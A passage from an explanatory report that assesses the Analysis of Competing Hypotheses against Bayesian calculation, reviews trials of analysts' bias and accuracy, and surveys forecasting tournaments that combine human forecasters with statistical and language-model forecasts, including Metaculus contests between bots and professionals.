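| Speaks Zebin; not educated to age 16 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% (−1) |
| Employed; not of high status | 25% (−1) | 25% (−1) | 10% (−2) | 10% (−2) |
| Speaks Zimban | 75% | 25% (−1) | 75% | 25% (−1) |
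| No political affiliation | 25% (−1) | 75% | 25% (−1) | 75% |
| Wears traditional clothing; not fair-skinned | 75% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| **ACH total** | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| **Share of the population** | 5% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| **Probability from Bayes' theorem** | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Applying it here means multiplying each tribe's share of the population by all 12 of its percentages, then scaling the four results so that they add up to 100%. The calculation assumes that the features are independent within each tribe. Conda's 12 percentages multiply to about 8.5 in a million, and multiplying that by its 30% share of the population gives 2.56 in a million. The corresponding results for Acanda, Bango and Dengo are 0.46, 0.82 and 1.71 in a million, so Conda's share of the total is 46%.

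ACH produces a four-way tie for two reasons. One is that it has no step for including base rates, which here are the tribes' shares of the population. On the features alone, the captive looks slightly more like an Acanda than a Conda (36% against 33%), but there are six times as many Condas. If an analyst added the population shares as a thirteenth row and scored it by the same rule, Acanda would fall to −9 and Bango to −8, but Conda and Dengo would still tie.

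The other reason is that counting inconsistencies discards information. Traditional clothing is nearly twice as common among the Acanda as among the Dengo, but neither tribe gets a negative rating for it. The ranking also depends on the cut-off for inconsistency, which ACH does not specify. An analyst who treated any match below 50% as inconsistent would put the Dengo last at −9, although they are the second most likely tribe.

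### Trials of bias and accuracy

Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, made the first comparison of ACH with less formal approaches. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes his results as mixed. ACH helped intelligence analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to another. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), however, reported that Folker had found a significant advantage for ACH.

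Cheikes and colleagues ran their own trial with 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked in intelligence analysis. Participants had to explain a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The three possible explanations were that a crewman rammed the gunpowder in too hard, that friction caused a spark, or that a gun captain planted a device. Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round. The researchers ordered the evidence so that it favored ramming and sabotage at first and friction by the end. Half of the participants used ACH as they read.

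Participants gave more weight to evidence that supported their current belief, although they still recognized contrary evidence as contrary. ACH reduced this bias only among those without analytic experience. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, attribute this partly to the experienced participants being less biased to begin with. The experiment split 24 people into four groups, too few to firmly establish either the benefit for inexperienced participants or its absence for experienced ones.

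A later trial by Martha Whitesmith was less encouraging. She found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived, according to *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020).

Reducing bias does not guarantee accurate answers, and the Iowa trial could not measure accuracy because nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion. The tribe problem has a calculable answer, so researchers can use it to measure accuracy. Mandel and colleagues gave it to 50 UK intelligence analysts, who had 14 months of experience on average. Half, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then had to use it. The others used any approach they liked and took the course afterwards. Dhami and colleagues analyzed the written notes of the same 50 people, so the two papers report the same trial.

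| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Ranked two or more tribes equal | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Correlation of rated with actual usefulness of evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Conclusion matched the analyst's own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

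The error is the average gap between an analyst's probabilities and the Bayesian ones. The difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 in favor of ACH to 0.11 against it, which makes a large benefit on this task unlikely but does not prove harm.

Both groups did badly. An analyst who ignored the evidence and wrote down 25% for each tribe would have had an error of only about 0.13, and one who copied out the population shares about 0.10. The analysts' probabilities added up to far more than 100% and were a poor guide to which tribes were more likely. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that this made it harder for the trial to detect a difference between the groups.

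ACH did help analysts judge which features were useful. However, in the ACH group, this skill was almost unrelated to the accuracy of their probabilities, while in the other group, analysts who judged usefulness well also tended to give more accurate probabilities. Mandel and colleagues tentatively suggest that ACH users focus on one item of evidence at a time and then combine the items with a crude sum.

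Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as the fifth step of ACH requires, and 19 counted supporting evidence too. Defenders of ACH could object that few of the analysts followed it properly, and Dhami and colleagues accept that they studied ACH as analysts practice it. But following the fifth step more strictly might not have helped much on this problem, since applying it faithfully can produce a four-way tie.

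Another objection is that real intelligence work never comes with every hypothesis listed and every percentage known. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a technique that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a harder one. That reply isn't conclusive, because the table is partly meant to help people keep track of more evidence than they can hold in mind, and 12 items may be too few to show the benefit. The Iowa trial used 60 items but was too small to settle the question.

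Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment they ran with a colleague, Irwin. Participants played the role of analysts and gave probabilities before and after using ACH. Their probabilities became less coherent and were not significantly more or less accurate than a control group's. The participants' averaged judgments were more accurate before ACH than after.

### Evidence of uncertain reliability

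The captive in the tribe problem had taken a truth serum, so analysts could trust everything they knew about him. Karvetski and Mandel's own experiment is closer to the border analyst's situation because it used claims from sources that might be wrong. The 227 participants, Canadian university graduates recruited online, judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each of the six cases contained claims from two informants and a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely".

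The informants had NATO grades, each with a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility. A1 means completely reliable and completely credible, and F3 means that the reliability cannot be judged and the information is possibly true. A reviewer of an opaque model similarly sees a claim and perhaps a grade, but not how the model arrived at the claim.

In one case, the background check called the suspect a likely street artist and an F3 informant agreed, but an A1 informant said he was a gang member. A participant might take "likely" to mean 75%, and trust the F3 informant to be right 55% of the time and the A1 informant 95%. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the suspect is a street artist would then rise from 75% to 79% after the F3 claim and fall to 16% after the A1 claim, leaving an 84% chance that he is a gang member.

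This version of ACH gave inconsistencies more weight when the participant rated the evidence as reliable and relevant. In the researchers' filled-in example, "gang member" scores −2.5 and "street artist" −4, so ACH favors the same answer as Bayes' theorem. But the technique has no step for converting these scores into 84% or any other probability.

There was no true answer, so the researchers tested coherence, meaning whether a participant's judgments were consistent with one another and with her own reading of the grades. ACH users did no better than the control group on any test. When a case was repeated with the two hypotheses swapped, ACH users' probabilities differed from their first answers by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with 18 in the control group. The difference between the groups was borderline statistically significant.

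Both groups were too cautious. The Bayesian probabilities calculated from each participant's reading of the evidence were, on average, 33 percentage points away from 50%. The participants' own probability estimates, scaled to add up to 100%, were on average only 13 points away from 50%.

ACH users also gave weight to uninformative claims. If an informant is as likely to be wrong as right, his claim should count equally for both hypotheses. In the ACH ratings, such claims still favored the hypothesis they named, with about a third of the effect of a claim that was certain to be true. On average, participants put the chance that an F3 claim, which comes from an informant of unknown reliability, was accurate at only 44%. Taken literally, this means that such a claim is wrong more often than right, so it should count slightly against the hypothesis it names.

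These participants were not analysts and learned ACH from one slide and some on-screen instructions. Coherent judgments can also be wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people handle graded claims than of how accurate trained analysts would be.

### Correcting and averaging probabilities

Mandel and colleagues also tested two statistical methods that do not require analysts to change how they think. The first replaces probabilities that do not add up to 1 with the closest set that does. For example, if an analyst gives the four tribes probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which total 1.2, the method subtracts 0.05 from each to give 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25.

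This correction reduced the average error of all 50 analysts by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. The improvement was about twice as large in the ACH group, and afterwards the two groups were almost equally accurate. ACH users seem to have done slightly worse mainly because their totals were more inflated. Simply dividing each probability by the total worked slightly better, with an error of 0.13.

The second method was to average the corrected probabilities of several analysts. Averaging across all 50 analysts cut the error to 0.09, 61% below the original figure. Most of the gain came from averaging the probabilities of just two or three analysts. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent did not help.

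These improvements are large, but the original judgments were poor. The average of 50 corrected analysts was only marginally more accurate than using the population shares as the answer. Averaging random numbers reduced error by a similar amount, because the averages approach 25% for each tribe, which is a reasonable answer to this problem. The analysts' judgments did contain some knowledge, however, since averaging more of them ranked the tribes more accurately, which did not happen with random numbers.

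Another correction addresses poor calibration. Mandel and colleagues cite research by Mandel and Barnes, who found that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident and that making them more extreme removed much of the bias. A conversion table, like the one suggested for Brier's rain forecasts, could make this correction automatically.

The first correction helps less when there are only two possible answers. The same UK analysts judged whether the captive belonged to a friendly or a hostile tribe, and their two probabilities added up to about 1 without correction. The graffiti participants' probabilities for two hypotheses did add up to more than 1, by 0.13 to 0.21 on average depending on the evidence. But if a reviewer gives only the probability of a clash, and the probability of no clash is calculated from it, there is no total to correct. Averaging could still help if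 several reviewers judged the warning independently, as it did in forecasting tournaments.

### Bias in both directions, and noise

In a broader critique published in 2018, Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock argued that SATs treat biases as if they ran in only one direction. A procedure that warns analysts against overconfidence can make them underconfident, and an agency that measures only overconfidence would count this as a success.

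The trials give some support to this argument. ACH is meant to stop analysts from relying only on evidence that supports a hypothesis, but of the 20 untrained UK analysts whose method was clear, 16 already weighed evidence on both sides and 4 counted only supporting evidence. For the 16, a rule against counting supporting evidence would have replaced a reasonable method with a one-sided one. Similarly, the graffiti participants' estimates were already too close to 50%, so a technique that encouraged more caution would have made them worse.

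They also criticize intelligence agencies for neglecting noise. Each step in an SAT is another judgment that different analysts, or the same analyst on different days, may make differently. The 12 items and four tribes in the UK trial, for example, required 48 separate ratings. Supporters of SATs tend to assume that breaking a judgment into small steps makes it more reliable.

Mandel and colleagues show how much this can matter with three analysts who agree about the evidence. All three think five items are mildly inconsistent with hypothesis A and that three are more strongly inconsistent with hypothesis B. They differ only in how readily they use the rating −2.

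| Analyst | Total for A | Ratings for B | Total for B | Hypothesis favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses −2 readily | −5 | −2, −2, −2 | −6 | A |
| Uses −2 sometimes | −5 | −2, −2, −1 | −5 | Neither |
| Uses −2 rarely | −5 | −1, −1, −1 | −3 | B |

The UK analysts' notes suggest this is a practical problem. Only 1 of the 25 ACH users applied the rating scale consistently across the evidence, compared with 4 of the 9 untrained analysts whose scoring Dhami and colleagues could assess. These samples are small, and the extra noise in the graffiti experiment was slight. The evidence is enough to reject the assumption that structure must reduce noise, but not to show that ACH generally adds much noise.

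### Quality of reasoning and transparency

Looser techniques have done better, though on a different measure. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) tested an online platform on which groups of professional analysts reasoned together and drafted reports using a new SAT, Contending Analyses. Their reports were much better reasoned than those they wrote using their organizations' usual methods (Cohen's d = 1.37). If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen report from the platform would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 83% of the time. Because the platform combined group work with a structured technique, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

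A web experiment with TRACE, a flexible tool, had a similar outcome. People who used it reasoned better than both people who worked unaided and people who followed a technique with a fixed order of steps.

In both cases, the researchers measured the quality of reasoning, not whether the conclusions were true. Better reasoning plausibly leads to more accurate conclusions, but the UK trial casts doubt on this. ACH users there considered more of the evidence, judged its usefulness better and were far more likely to test how sensitive their conclusions were, but they chose the correct tribe about as often as everyone else.

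Heuer argued in a 2009 lecture that accuracy is a problematic test of ACH, because the less likely outcome can follow a sound probability judgment. This is true of a single forecast, but a Brier score averaged over many forecasts largely removes the difficulty. The tribe problem avoids it, because analysts' estimates can be compared with the correct probability.

A stronger argument for SATs is that they make analysis transparent. Heuer's chapter recommends ACH for controversial issues, where analysts may want to leave an "audit trail" of what they considered and how they reached their judgment. A completed table lets a colleague see which items an analyst weighed and challenge a particular rating.

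However, the trail is useful only if the analyst's conclusion follows from it. In the UK trial, 9 of the 25 ACH users gave a final answer that did not match their own table. A supervisor who read only the table would have misunderstood how these analysts reached their conclusions, although one who compared it with the answer would at least have known to ask about the mismatch. When a reviewer changes an opaque model's output, the table can record why the reviewer changed it, but it can't show why the model produced it.

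### From human evidence to model output

No participant in these trials reviewed a model's output, and no trial compared a reviewer with a model-alone baseline. The trials therefore cannot show whether an analyst who used ACH would improve or worsen a model's 70% warning. The effects may also differ in size for model outputs, since people may trust a machine's probability more or less than an informant's claim.

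The flaws in ACH's arithmetic do carry over, because they don't depend on where the evidence comes from. Suppose the border model is well calibrated, and the analyst's colleague reports that troops are leaving. Suppose such reports are twice as common when no clash follows as when one does, and the model's estimate doesn't already reflect the withdrawal. The model's 70% means odds of 7 to 3 in favor of a clash. The report halves them to 7 to 6, or 54%. If the model's estimate had been 95%, the same report would have lowered it only to 90%.

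In an ACH table, the warning becomes one row and the report another. The analyst might give "no clash" a −1 because of the warning and "clash" a −1 because of the report, which would be a tie. With the 95% warning, she could at most change the first rating to −2, which would put "clash" ahead by one point. The table cannot show the difference between 54% and 90%.

A calibrated model's probability is better treated as a base rate from which the analyst adjusts. ACH has no step for this, and the UK analysts who used it were much less likely than the others to take the population shares into account. It is reasonable to predict from the trial that they would also give a model's probability too little weight, but nobody in the trial saw one.

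ACH may also make double counting worse. In the experiment with Irwin, ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, even more so when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. A reviewer could easily make this mistake by entering the model's warning and the satellite images it was based on as separate rows.

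## Forecasting tournaments that paired people with statistical models

In forecasting tournaments, people predict real events. One tournament showed some participants a statistical model's forecast before they gave their own, which is closer to the border analyst's job than any trial of ACH. The organizers write questions with a deadline and a clear rule for deciding the answer, such as "How much crude oil will Iraq produce in May 2018?" Participants divide 100% among the possible answers and can revise their forecasts until the question closes. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes these contests as a fair way to find out which people, teams or algorithms give more accurate probabilities, and on which topics.

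Organizers usually compute a Brier score for each day that a question is open and average the results. Suppose a forecaster gives a clash a 60% chance for five days and a 90% chance for the next five, and the clash then happens. On the 0-to-1 scale, her daily score is 0.16 for the first five days and 0.01 for the rest, for an average of 0.085. A forecaster who said 90% on all ten days would have scored 0.01.

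### Selection, training and teams

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, sponsored the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found support for three methods:

- Training taught forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates when they had them.
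- Teams let forecasters share information and discuss their reasons.
- Tracking put the top 2% of the first year's forecasters, the superforecasters, into elite teams.

Mellers and colleagues found that skill was surprisingly consistent among 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the top performers stayed highly accurate for two years in a row. If they had merely been lucky, their scores should have fallen back toward the average in later years. Working together may explain some of their lead, since the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that members of elite teams were more likely than others to share news and question their teammates.

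Satopää and colleagues built a statistical model to find out why these methods worked. It treats all the evidence that bears on an event, including evidence nobody has yet, as a single number Z*, with a variance of 1. The event happens if Z* is above zero. A forecaster works from her own impression of the evidence, Z, and three quantities describe how that impression differs from Z*:

- Bias is the mean of Z minus the mean of Z*.
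- Information is the covariance of Z and Z*, which runs from 0 for no knowledge to 1 for perfect foresight.
- Noise is the variance of Z minus that covariance, or the part of her impression that varies without any connection to the outcome.

Nobody can separate these in a single forecast, but they produce different patterns across many questions. The calculation assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, because they would otherwise correct for them.

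The table compares the groups' Brier scores, on the 0-to-1 scale, 30 days before each question was settled. The last three columns give the estimated reduction in the first group's score from each source. These estimates come from the fitted model, so they do not add up exactly to the observed change.

| Comparison | Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
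| Untrained and trained individuals | 0.21, 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Untrained and trained teams | 0.18, 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Untrained individuals and untrained teams | 0.22, 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.19, 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14, 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19, 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

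Noise reduction was the largest source of improvement in every comparison, even for training, which the project had designed to reduce bias. Superforecasters had more information than untrained individuals (0.60 against 0.32), but the difference in noise was greater (0.28 against 1.02).

This result depends partly on how Satopää and colleagues define noise. They count overconfidence as noise and use "bias" only for probabilities that are too high or too low overall, so some of what they call noise is a consistent error that a conversion table could correct. The project also selected superforecasters for their good scores, which very noisy forecasters were unlikely to achieve.

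Still, the result matters for review because training and teamwork helped mostly by removing the kind of error that reviewers add when they adjust the same forecast differently.

Tournaments can also distort forecasts. In the last ten days before a question closed, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary trained teams, apparently because they moved their forecasts to zero too early. Satopää and colleagues suspect the superforecasters were trying to finish first. Cutting a 5% forecast to 0.5% slightly improves the score if the event doesn't happen, so a forecaster who cares about rank may accept an occasional large penalty.

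### Skill weighting and extremizing

Tournament teams also improve accuracy by using a formula to combine forecasts. Two common refinements of the simple average are to give more weight to people with better records and to move the combined probability away from 50%, which is called extremizing.

Extremizing makes sense when people have different evidence. Suppose two analysts both start at 50%, and each then finds independent evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but their combined evidence justifies a higher forecast. Each finding multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the combined odds are 49 to 9, or 84%. If both had read the same report, 70% would be correct and extremizing would make the forecast overconfident. The right amount of extremizing therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which organizers have to estimate from past questions.

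Satopää and colleagues found that more complex methods of combining forecasts improve on individual forecasts by reducing bias and extracting more information, as well as by reducing noise. Their examples include prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens.

### Forecasts from a working intelligence unit

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts that fifteen analysts had made as part of their ordinary work between 2005 and 2011. The analysts worked in a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa, and they had attached numerical probabilities to the forecasts in internal versions of their reports.

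The average Brier score was 0.074 on the 0-to-1 scale. Giving the predicted events' overall frequency as every forecast would have scored 0.240. About 94% of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. These scores can't be compared directly with tournament scores, because the analysts chose what to forecast and may have faced easier questions. Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts with ambiguous outcomes, but counting these as partly right or unknown raised the score only to 0.090.

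The main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult or important questions. Mandel and Barnes corrected it with a standard extremizing formula, which turns a forecast f into

f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

This method raises the odds to the power a. The best value of a was 2.2, which turns 70% into 87%. With that value, the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. A simpler table that moved 75% to 90%, and 90% to 100%, reduced the gap to 4.6 points.

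The researchers' figures imply a less dramatic improvement in the Brier score, from 0.074 to about 0.060, because the formula improves calibration but not discrimination. They also chose the value of *a* using the same forecasts on which they tested it, so it might work less well on new ones. They advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before adopting the correction. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found good calibration with some underconfidence, and no evidence that easy topics explained most of the analysts' success.

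Managers had already reviewed these forecasts, and analysts had normally consulted other experts and officials. The data contain only the reviewed versions, so they show that a process with human review can produce accurate forecasts, but not whether the review made them more accurate. The review might even have caused some of the underconfidence, since analysts expected to defend their judgments to skeptical readers.

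### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA's next contest, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, tested whether statistical models could improve a crowd's forecasts. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports on the second season, which ran from April to November 2019. The team's system, SAGE, had 547 users, and a separate control group had 538 people. Both groups came from the same pool of paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They forecast the same 398 questions on topics such as elections, disease, oil prices and battle deaths.

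The models were simple, and most of the forecasts users saw came from ARIMA, a standard method that projects a series of numbers forward from its own past values. ARIMA can extend a trend in exchange rates but can't take account of news. The rules required fully automatic forecasts, sometimes within hours of the organizers announcing a new data source, so the team had little chance to build specialized models.

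The researchers randomly assigned each SAGE user to one of three displays. One group saw a chart of past data, another saw the chart with the model's forecast, and the third could also change the model's settings or adjust its forecast directly. Charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 of the 398 questions. The control group used a different platform that had no charts or model forecasts.

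Each side could submit many versions of its combined forecast. SAGE's best official version scored 0.3065 on the 0-to-2 scale, and the control group's best scored 0.3398, so SAGE's error was about 10% lower. However, SAGE's best version also used the control group's forecasts, so it had about twice as many people's forecasts to draw on, along with the models.

Benjamin and colleagues later recalculated the scores to see where the gap of 0.0333 had come from. The middle two scores below are approximate.

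| What the combined forecast used | Brier score | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Control forecasts, control group's best formula | 0.3398 | |
| Control forecasts, SAGE's formula | 0.330 | 31% |
| Control and SAGE users' forecasts, SAGE's formula | 0.308 | 66% |
| The same, with model forecasts added | 0.3065 | 3% |

SAGE's formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had good records, updated often in small steps or wrote detailed reasons. It differed from the others in extremizing less. Early in the season it moved the combined forecasts toward the middle, and by the end it extremized them only lightly.

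### How much the models contributed

The 3% in the table seems to conflict with a later part of the same paper, which reports larger gains from the models. On questions where the team's strongest model was available, adding model forecasts to the formula improved the Brier score by 2% to 3%. Showing people a model's forecast before they gave their own improved their combined forecast by 6%.

The 3% is a share of the gap, so it amounts to only 0.001, or about 0.3% of the Brier score. The 2% to 3% is a share of the score itself, but only on some questions. About 45% of questions had a clear data series. If the strongest model covered those questions, and they were about as hard as the rest, the gain across all questions would be roughly 0.003 to 0.004.

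That is still higher than 0.001, and the size of the crowd may explain part of the difference. The formula gave a model the weight of eight average forecasters on questions with a data series, and four on others. The two groups made about 380 forecasts per question, and the formula kept the latest 40%, or around 150. Eight more forecasts would have carried only about 5% of the weight by the end of an average question.

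The 6% gain from seeing the models is included in the 66% credited to SAGE users' forecasts, not in the last row of the table, because two of the three SAGE groups had seen model forecasts. On the same assumptions, it could account for at most about a quarter of the gap, and probably less, since the final pool also included many people who saw no model. So the models probably contributed more than 3%, but most of the improvement came from other sources. None of these separate effects of the models was statistically significant.

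The models were more useful when fewer people were forecasting. The team deleted random groups of users to simulate a crowd spread over more questions, and including model forecasts prevented much of the resulting loss of accuracy in the combined forecast. In another simulation, dropping the worst-performing users and limiting forecasts on popular questions improved the score from 0.397 to 0.375 while using only 38% of the forecasts.

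### Who gained from seeing a model's forecast

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that only skilled forecasters benefited from access to the models. The table shows individual scores, adjusted for the difficulty of each question. Lower scores are better, and a difference of 1 equals one standard deviation.

| Display | Mean | Median | Best quarter scored below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chart or model (control) | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
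| Chart | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Chart and model forecast | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Chart, model forecast and controls | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The control group had the best mean and median scores. People with model forecasts did better than the control group only at the better end of the range. On questions with charts, the corresponding figures differed only slightly, at −0.618 for the group that saw the chart and model forecast and −0.545 for the control group.

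This is weak evidence that skill made the models useful. Scores were more spread out in the group that saw the chart and model forecast than in the other groups. Greater spread makes the best scores look better and the worst look worse, even if skill doesn't affect how people use a model. A stronger test would measure skill beforehand and compare the accuracy of equally skilled people with and without the model.

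The interactive controls did not help. Participants rarely used them, and the group that had them did poorly on the questions with charts. A half-hour of training in probability and in how to combine a model's forecast with one's own knowledge seems to have helped more. People who took it were later more accurate than those who had read ordinary articles about forecasting (d = 0.56). The comparison doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

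Results from the competition's first season, in 2018, were less favorable. *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (Beger and Ward, 2018) compared forecasts from unpaid volunteers, paid workers and the model. These are the average Brier scores, on a scale from 0 to 2, for questions that had both a chart and a model forecast.

| Forecaster | Saw neither | Saw chart | Saw chart and model forecast |
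|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Paid workers | 0.39 | – | 0.38 |
| Model alone | 0.39 | – | – |

Volunteers who never saw the model's forecast did better than those who saw it. Those who saw it still beat the model-alone baseline, so their review could be said to have improved its output. On the ten questions where the model outperformed every human group, volunteers who had seen its forecast scored 24% worse than the average of all groups, and volunteers who had seen neither chart nor forecast scored 13% better.

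The question about Iraqi oil shows how a bad model forecast might mislead people. The system used the wrong data, which put production in the wrong answer category. Volunteers who saw the chart and the forecast averaged 0.45, compared with 0.11 for those who saw neither. The official figures were public, so a careful reviewer could have caught the mistake. But these averages come from only 21 and 5 forecasts, respectively. Also, five forecasts from people who saw the same faulty chart without the model's forecast averaged 0.07.

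The first season's results do not prove that seeing the model's forecasts made people less accurate, because volunteers chose which questions to answer and software faults changed what they saw from week to week. The chart-only group also did best on questions that had no chart (0.26, against 0.31 and 0.38 for the other groups), which suggests that it differed from them in other ways. In a regression, seeing a chart helped slightly and seeing a model forecast hurt slightly, but the factors Beger and Ward examined explained only about 1% of the variation in scores.

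### The weight people gave to the model

Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, estimated how far SAGE volunteers moved toward the model's forecast. Their example question closed in June 2018, so the data appear to come from the first season. They assumed that each final forecast y was a weighted average

y = αx + (1 − α)m

where m is the model's forecast and x is what the person would have said without it. If α is 1, the person ignored the model, and if α is 0, she copied it.

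Nobody asked these volunteers for x, so Abeliuk and colleagues inferred it from other volunteers, who had seen the same chart without the model's forecast. Suppose those people average 40%, the model gives 70%, and people who see the model's forecast average 44%. The second group has moved 4 of the 30 points toward the model, so α is 26/30, or 0.87. The researchers also used the spread of the forecasts, since people who all move part of the way toward one number should end up closer together. For each question and period, they chose the α that best fit both the average and the spread.

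The average α was 0.86, so the model's forecast got a weight of only 14%.

Skilled forecasters gave the model more weight. The researchers split the volunteers into a better and a worse half by their skill on 126 other questions that had no model forecasts. When the model did not support a group's existing view, α was about 0.85 for the better half and 0.93 for the worse half.

When the model supported people's view, meaning that its forecast leaned the same way and was more certain, α was lower by about 0.04 in the better half and 0.08 in the worse half. If people would have said 60%, for example, a model forecast of 70% supports their view, but one of 50% does not. Less skilled forecasters thus used the model mostly when it supported their view, which is when a reviewer is least likely to correct a mistake. However, simulations suggested that this habit did little damage overall, and that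 nearly all of the damage came from poor model forecasts.

Skilled forecasters were also somewhat able to tell when the model was worth following. When the model's accuracy relative to people rose by one standard deviation, skilled forecasters' α fell by 0.046. For less skilled forecasters, the change was 0.015, which was not statistically significant.

Abeliuk and colleagues consider the 14% weight that people gave the model reasonable unless people have strong grounds to expect the model to do better than they would. The combination formula favors equal weights when two unbiased sources are equally accurate, but ARIMA sometimes performed much worse than people. The simulations suggested that trusting the model more would have improved accuracy on questions where its forecasts were good, but reduced it by more where they were bad.

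The estimate of 0.86 has several weaknesses:

- It describes a group. An average shift of 14% could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot.
- It can't separate confidence in one's own view from distrust of the model.
- It relies on the chart-only volunteers to show what the others would have said. These volunteers apparently belonged to the group that did unusually well even on questions without charts. Separate estimates for the two skill levels would remove only part of that problem.
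- People who saw the chart could extend the trend themselves. The 14% is therefore the weight they gave to the model's forecast on top of the data behind it.

### Adjustment by people or combination by formula

A formula has one clear advantage over the volunteers because it can set weights based on past scores instead of on whether the model agrees with someone. SAGE's formula could also use a forecast from every person and every model without anyone having to be persuaded. But the competition does not show that combining forecasts by formula works better than letting people adjust them. In 2019, the estimated gain from showing people the model was larger than the gain from adding the model to the formula, but neither was statistically significant, and the first season's estimate for showing people the model was in the opposite direction.

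A larger gain seemed possible. SAGE's best time-series model beat the average human forecast and came close to the best combination of forecasts from people who had seen no model. The two tended to do well on different questions, with a correlation of only about 0.3 between their scores.

That correlation compares the sizes of errors and ignores their direction, so it is not the r in the combination formula. On yes-or-no questions the person and the model always err in the same direction, so r is likely to be higher, and averaging cancels less error than a figure of 0.3 suggests. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of research on combining people and machines, lists how to handle correlated forecasts among the field's main gaps.

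The team also could not reliably tell in advance when to prefer the model. Late in the season, they trained an algorithm to predict which model forecasts would beat the combined human forecast. Given one model forecast that beat it and one that did not, the algorithm would rank them correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This makes it hard for a formula to choose between the model and the humans, and it suggests that a reviewer would also struggle unless she knew something specific about the case.

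The competition's combined forecasts drew on many people, so one person's poor adjustment had little effect and opposite mistakes could cancel out. But if the border analyst alone decides what happens to the 70%, there are no other people's judgments to reduce the effect of her mistakes.

The results are also a limited guide to newer models because the models tested were simple. Anyone who read the news had information that ARIMA lacked, but people may have much less to add to AI forecasters that search the news.

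## Forecasting tournaments with language models

A typical AI system in today's forecasting tournaments searches for recent articles, prompts one or more large language models for a probability, and combines the answers. If the border analyst's 70% comes from a system like this, how much she can improve it depends partly on how well these systems now forecast.

### Professional forecasters against bots

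Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run contests between AI bots and professional forecasters since 2024. For the spring 2026 contest, it chose ten professionals with excellent records on the site. They answered 99 scored questions that Metaculus picked at random from the bots' questions. They had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, and neither side saw the other's forecasts.

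The main comparison is between two teams. Metaculus ranked the bots on other questions, which the professionals did not answer, and made the top ten the bot team. This avoided picking bots that had merely been lucky on the questions that counted. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts, and the score was

100 × ln(b/h)

where b is the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened and h is the probability that the professionals gave to it. If the bots say 60% and the professionals say 70%, the bots score −15 if the event happens and +29 if it does not. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

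| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
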